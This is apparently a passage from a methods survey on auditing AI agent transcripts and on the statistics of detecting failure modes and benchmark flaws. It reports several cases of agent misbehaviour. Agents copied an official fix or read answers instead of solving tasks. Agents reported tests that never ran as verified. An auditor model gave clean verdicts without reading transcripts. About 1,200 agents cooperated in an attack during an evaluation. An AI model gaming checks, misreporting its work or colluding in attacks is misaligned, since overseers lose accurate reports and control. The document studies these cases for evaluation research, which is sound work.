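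They pair this with a test of the auditor. Its null hypothesis is that her strategy will settle, within a set budget, on groups where the model performs below the threshold. Rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit. Passing shows the model is sound in general only if the strategy would eventually find any existing failure mode, so a weak auditor's pass can be statistically valid yet provide little evidence about the model.

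### When new queries are not independent

New queries avoid reusing data, but they can still depend on one another. A single call to a language model writes all 30 prompts for a DISCO round, so they may share a style or topic. In agent evaluations, ten new runs of one task form a block, just as stored runs do. The error from this dependence compounds when an e-process multiplies e-values across rounds. If dependence raises the average of each e-value from 1 to 1.2, the product averages about 1.7 after three rounds.

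The remedy for dependent observations is to update the evidence by block. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how vision-language models read financial charts, calculates one score for each independent episode and bets on those scores. It warns that shuffling dependent observations doesn't make them independent. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops e-processes for regression models whose outcomes come in blocks.

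A provider can also change the model during the search, which breaks DISCO's fourth assumption. An evaluator who uses a commercial interface may not notice. *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (2026) studies the related problem of choosing prompts one at a time to identify which of several known models is behind an interface. It accounts for the resources needed to build the test prompts as well as to use them. An evaluator could keep a small set of such prompts and repeat them between rounds to check that the model has not changed.

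## What audits of real agent transcripts have found

Auditors of real evaluation logs have no list of the failures the logs contain, so trust in their findings depends on how they chose the transcripts, what they compared them with, and who checked the results. Published audits vary widely on all three, and few try to limit the share of false findings.

### Agents that propose and test patterns

Some failures are visible only when someone compares several transcripts. Meerkat, a system Stein and colleagues introduced in April 2026, looks for such failures by combining clustering with a search by a language-model agent.

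*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of search among several types of agent. Scouts read a small sample of the log and propose hypotheses. Each investigator tests one hypothesis on the whole log. It has a language model extract a feature from every transcript, compares how often the feature occurs in different groups, such as successes and failures, and labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. An orchestrator decides when to use more scouts or investigators, and writes a report from the confirmed hypotheses. The agents access the log through code that returns mostly summaries, so the log can be far larger than a language model could read at once.

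On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, 112 incorrect transcripts used Python. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 transcripts but did not notice the mistake in any of them.

These counts are much more useful than a few striking examples, but all 112 transcripts had wrong answers. If the code ran and the answer was still wrong, a faulty model is one of the few remaining explanations, so the finding partly repeats the fact that the answer was wrong. A stronger analysis would compare how often agents cross-check in correct and incorrect transcripts. The 19 cross-checks are also too few to show that cross-checking never works, because no successes in 19 independent attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 15%.

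The scouts' sample is part of the log that the investigators test, so the transcripts that suggested a pattern also count as evidence for it. Suppose a log has 250 transcripts and a harmless pattern has a true rate of 4%. The scouts notice it because 5 of the 25 transcripts they read happen to contain it. The other 225 contain about nine more cases, so the investigator measures a rate of 5.6%. Leaving the scouts' transcripts out of the test would remove this bias and shrink the test data by only a tenth. Manglik and colleagues mention distributional statistics and comparisons between groups but describe no correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

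Their evaluation measures whether the reports are useful. Twelve professional software engineers each had 90 minutes to improve the scaffold of a spreadsheet-editing agent, using one of two reports on the agent. Insights Generator wrote one report, and Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote the other with the help of subagents. The unmodified scaffold passed 27.0% of the held-out tasks. The modified scaffolds passed 57.4% on average when engineers used the Insights Generator report and 43.2% when they used the Claude Code report (p = 0.016).

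All six engineers in each group worked from the same report, so their scores are not independent measurements of the system that produced it. The p-value is good evidence that one report was more useful than the other, but, as Manglik and colleagues acknowledge, a second pair of reports from the same two systems might have given a different result. In a similar study with longer professional tasks and eight engineers per group, the scores were 20.5% and 18.4%, compared with 19.4% for the unmodified scaffold (p = 0.053).

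A useful report may still contain false findings. Twelve experts rated all 23 findings from one report by each system. Insights Generator scored slightly higher for depth and slightly lower for correctness, but neither difference was significant. The experts hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

In an automated test, a coding agent repeatedly revised the spreadsheet scaffold, using a new report each round, and raised the pass rate from just over 40% to 84%. It reached 78% without any reports or transcripts, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the findings. On the longer professional tasks, the best revision solved 42 of 144 with reports from Insights Generator and 35 without them. That advantage appeared only when the system had an unlimited budget. With a limit of $10 or $25 per round, the orchestrator sent out no investigators, yet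 the revised scaffold solved about as many tasks as with a $50 limit, when investigators took part. Each result comes from a single trial, so random variation could easily hide small effects of testing.

Manglik and colleagues also built four simpler systems that applied significance tests, clustering and similar methods to 40 to 60 hand-derived features, and had a language model write up the results. A judge preferred Insights Generator in all 48 comparisons. But the judge's rubric gave credit for a clear mechanism, specific detail and practical advice, all of which a false finding can have.

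### Flaws in benchmarks

An agent may fail repeatedly because the benchmark is faulty, or succeed because the benchmark reveals the answer. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built judges to look for four such flaws: access to the correct answer, broken tools, answers that are easy to guess, and unclear answer formats. Each judge scored transcripts from 0 to 3, and scores of 2 or more counted as flags.

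GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged 256 to 1,081 test transcripts per flaw, drawn from five benchmarks. People then did 742 reviews, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, and weighted the results to represent the full set.

| Flaw | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| Access to the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 62% |
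| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% | 31% |
| Easy to guess | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% | 62% |
| Easy to guess | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% | 69% |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 16% |
| Broken tools | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | 12% |

Weighting changed some of these figures substantially. Among the transcripts that people reviewed for unclear answer formats, GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of the 20 with a real flaw, or 70%. Its weighted sensitivity was 25%, because each unflagged transcript that people reviewed represented many others that nobody had read. The estimate depends heavily on the six missed cases, and its 95% interval runs from 13% to 51%.

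The true figures may be worse, because reviewers of the test transcripts could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Reviewers of the development transcripts did not see them. Mohl and colleagues also warn that people may have missed flaws in long transcripts.

The confirmed flaws were still worth finding, because one confirmed case of this kind is enough to justify repairing a task. In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce published research by running its code. One task required the labels on a final plot, and the agent read them in the plotting script without running the analysis. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents must fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the repository's history and copied it, including the explanatory comment.

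The false flags also followed patterns. The judges wrongly flagged almost all CVE-Bench transcripts for access to the answer, even though that benchmark asks agents to exploit known security weaknesses and they are supposed to look for hidden information. GPT-5.4 mistook the ordinary conversation format of another benchmark for a leak. In CORE-Bench, it reported missing software as a broken tool, although installing the software is part of the task.

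Such errors look just like a recurring failure, and a significance test could make them more convincing. Overall, GPT-5.4 wrongly flags 16% of clean transcripts for access to the answer. At that rate, 80 clean CVE-Bench transcripts would produce about 13 flags. If GPT-5.4 flags nearly all 80, the p-value will be close to zero, but only because its error rate on this benchmark is much higher than its average. An analyst therefore needs to measure the error rate separately for each benchmark before using it in a test.

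Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a violation rate of 5% or more requires finding no violations in about 75 transcripts if people read them and catch 80% of violations, or in about 120 if a judge reads them and catches half. At the lowest sensitivity in their results, 17%, it requires about 350. A judge with a specificity of 89% would also flag about 13 of 120 clean transcripts, so someone would have to read and dismiss those flags before the analyst could report no violations. The calculation treats transcripts as independent, but a flaw in a task can affect every run of it.

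The audit had no reference sample and no FDR control. The judges were also more likely to flag a transcript when the agent tried to exploit the flaw than when it did the task honestly, so two agents can produce different flag rates on the same faulty benchmark.

### Half of an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, and these errors had a large effect on the scores. They began with tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often, since both patterns can indicate a faulty task. They used these tasks to write instructions for two judges. The judges saw the prompt, the transcript, the agent's submission and the official answer, but not the score, and decided whether the submission deserved to pass. The researchers then checked each task by hand. In nine tasks, the official answer conflicted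 with the airline's policy. Eight others had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

The 13 agents' average score, meaning the chance that an agent succeeds in five attempts out of five, was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained. This implies an average of only 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing them was right if errors had made them impossible, but the higher score doesn't show that they were faulty, because removing the hardest tasks from a benchmark with no errors would also raise the score. The evidence of faults comes from the manual checks and from another research group that had already found many of the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that group's work only after finishing their own analysis.

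They also looked for agents that broke the airline's rules when a customer pressured them. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for an exception, and a judge counted how often each agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

Both agents faced the same 13 tasks, so each can serve as a reference for the other. Claiming that GPT-4 Turbo is easier to persuade in general would require testing the difference by swapping the two agents' labels within each task, correcting for the 78 possible pairs of agents, and trying new tasks.

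Kirgis and colleagues recommend reporting separately how common a behaviour is in successful runs and in failed runs. If agents cheat only in runs that fail, for example, the cheating hasn't inflated the benchmark score. They also warn against claims about causes unless researchers have deliberately changed something and observed the effect.

### Twenty-nine findings without known answers

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) study failures in which each agent's action looks reasonable but the group breaks a rule. For example, several customer-service agents may each give a customer a credit within their own limit, but the total exceeds the company's cap. This happened in 47 of 60 runs of a simulated company.

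They also built an auditor agent that looks for such failures in transcripts. It must name the broken rule, trace how the failure developed, and quote the steps that support its conclusion. They tried it on 100 transcripts from an existing collection of multi-agent runs, with nine or ten from each of eleven combinations of agent framework and benchmark. The auditor reported one finding in each of 29 transcripts and none in the other 71.

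A program confirmed that all 95 pieces of cited evidence matched the transcripts. This check catches invented quotations, but a finding can quote a transcript accurately and still be wrong. Ma and colleagues didn't compare the findings with the collection's own labels, which came from another language model, so nobody knows how many of the 29 findings are correct or how many failures the other 71 transcripts contain.

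Their test on simulated workplaces doesn't fill this gap. They gave the auditor 100 transcripts, 44 of which contained a failure that the simulation was designed to detect. The auditor reported a problem in all 44, but also in 33 of the other 56. If all 33 were false alarms, its specificity would be 41% and its precision 57%.

Many of the findings that the labels didn't cover were probably real failures, because the labels covered only one kind of failure per simulation. In one of the 33 transcripts, an agent told a colleague that HR had confirmed an employee's transfer, but the company's HR record showed the employee's current team and no sign of a move. In a later batch of 100 transcripts, Ma and colleagues examined 30 such findings and judged 28 of them to be real failures of some kind. They were judging their own system's findings, so an independent check would be more convincing.

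The simulation results can't be used to correct the count of 29. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 41%, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an impossible failure rate of −73%, because an auditor with that specificity would have flagged about 59 of the 100 transcripts even if all of them had been clean. Either most of the extra findings in the simulations were real, or the auditor behaves differently on transcripts from other sources, or both.

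The researchers drew almost equal numbers of transcripts from each of the eleven combinations, regardless of how many each contained, so the 29% isn't an estimate for the whole collection either. The findings also varied widely. The auditor reported a problem in seven of nine transcripts from HyperAgent, a system that repairs software, and in none of nine from another system solving school mathematics problems.

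In all seven HyperAgent findings, the system treated a check as successful when it had failed or never finished. In one, an agent couldn't run a test because a library was missing, so it passed on the output it expected. A second agent took this for a real result and declared the repair verified. This closely resembles the false test reports in the running example, and seven cases in nine transcripts make the pattern a strong candidate for a recurring failure mode. An analyst could test this by writing a fixed definition and having people apply it to new HyperAgent transcripts and to those of another software agent on the same tasks.

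Results also depend on which model does the auditing. On the same simulated transcripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported problems in all 44 that contained the expected failure, while Grok 4.20 did so in only 18. Records of Grok's work show that it often gave a clean verdict before its commands to read the transcript had returned any output. An evaluator who saw only the verdicts might have been reassured, so evaluators should check that a judge actually read a transcript before counting that transcript as clean.

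### Which failures people write down

An auditor can also collect failures that other people have reported, but then the reporting influences which failures look common. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) gathered 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They labelled each record with one of 65 failure types and the stage of work at which the failure arose.

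| Share of records | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Failure while carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| External tool or service failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Misinterpreted input | 8.6% | 1.0% |

Planning failures are more prominent in papers, and broken tools are more prominent on GitHub. Li and colleagues tested the differences between the two sources, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. They also resampled whole papers and repositories to allow for dependence between records. The difference in failures during execution was 46.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 39.1 to 53.6. Resampling this way made little difference, as an interval that treated every record as independent ran from 39.4 to 53.2. This is probably because 229 repositories contributed records and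 none supplied more than 8.9% of them.

The two collections therefore differ by far more than chance would explain, but this doesn't mean that failures during execution are more common in practice than the papers suggest. If planning errors and broken tools occurred equally often, but developers reported one in 100 broken tools and only one in 1,000 planning errors, about 91% of the reports would concern broken tools. Such a difference in reporting is plausible, because a crash produces an error message, while a poor plan may just lead to a mediocre answer.

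The search may have added to the difference. The researchers looked for GitHub records with words such as "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", which are more likely to appear in reports of failures during execution. Across the four groups of search terms they used to find agent projects, the share of these failures ranged from 51% to 89%. Li and colleagues state that their percentages don't estimate how common failures are in real use. Neither collection includes the successful runs needed to calculate a failure rate.

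Their list of failure types is better supported than the percentages. Once the list was final, they applied it to 69 new records from 12 later studies, and 68 fitted an existing type. Two people labelling the same samples agreed on the type with a kappa of 0.65 for GitHub and 0.72 for papers. An evaluator could choose candidate failure types from the list before opening her own log, then measure how often each occurs there.

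The labels also help separate failures that look alike. Of the 771 GitHub records in which an agent failed while taking an action, 61% had causes outside the agent, such as an unavailable service. A judge that labelled all of them "failed tool call" would group together problems that need different fixes.

### One incident with about 1,200 agents

METR's review of the attack on Hugging Face in August 2026 covered about 1,200 OpenAI agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Even at one minute each, reading them all would take one person almost 1,200 hours, which helps explain why METR relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Investigators of such incidents usually follow links between records, reading a suspicious message and then tracing who wrote it and who acted on it. This works well for reconstructing events, but it favours records connected with the attack, so the share of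 suspicious messages among those read can't be used to estimate the share among all messages.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can cooperate in an attack during an evaluation. Like a verified database deletion, it doesn't need a p-value. Evaluators can also search for similar messages in logs where nobody noticed an attack.

But it can't show how often such attacks happen. The agents exchanged messages, so the 1,200 transcripts form a single block. Even a correlation of 0.3 between agents would give a design effect of about 361, and the transcripts would carry only as much information about the rate as three or four independent ones. If one agent's idea started the attack, the number of agents who joined shows how far the idea spread within that group, but not how often another group would have the same idea.

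The incident was also selected because something had gone wrong. To estimate a rate, an evaluator would have to count comparable evaluations in which groups of agents could communicate, including those where nothing happened. Or she could run new groups in a sealed environment, give each group its own empty message board, and count each group as one trial. If none of ten groups attempted an attack, she could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of such groups would. Adding more agents to each group wouldn't lower that limit.

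### Missed failures and false findings

Researchers who build search tools tend to report how many known failures the tools find or how many of their flags are correct, while those who develop statistical tests focus on the rate of false findings. The table below compares what the audits measured.

| Audit | Missed failures | False findings | Comparison used | Control of false findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
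| Manglik and colleagues | no rate given | expert ratings of correctness | groups within the log | none described |
| Mohl and colleagues | sensitivity of 17% to 93% | specificity and precision | none | human review of a sample |
| Kirgis and colleagues | no rate given | manual check of each task | other agents on the same tasks | human review |
| Ma and colleagues, simulations | 44 of 44 expected failures found | extra findings in 33 of 56 transcripts | runs without the expected failure | evidence checks |
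| Ma and colleagues, outside transcripts | unknown | unknown | none | check of quotations only |
| Li and colleagues | unknown | agreement between people on labels | papers against GitHub | Benjamini-Hochberg, for differences between sources |

Only Mohl and colleagues, among those in the table, estimated both kinds of error on transcripts without planted failures. But their estimates describe individual transcripts, not failure modes, and an apparent flaw can consist entirely of false flags, as nearly happened with CVE-Bench.

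Ma and colleagues also report both kinds of result for their simulations, though the 33 extra findings may not all be errors. Studies in the testing literature often report both when the answers are known. The experiments with conformal p-values measured power as well as the FDR, and Repantis and colleagues simulated both false alarms and missed patterns. Madras and colleagues could measure both on artificial data, but for real models they could only estimate the FDR and count verified findings.

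Raising a tool's sensitivity can lower its precision. When Mohl and colleagues counted a flag from either of their two judges, sensitivity for access to the answer was 75% and precision was 37%. When they averaged the two scores and rounded down, sensitivity fell to 39% and precision rose to 64%. The first rule suits a team that will read every flagged transcript and wants to miss as little as possible. The second gives a shorter list with fewer false flags, but more than a third of the flags are still wrong, so they also need human review before anyone reports a recurring flaw.
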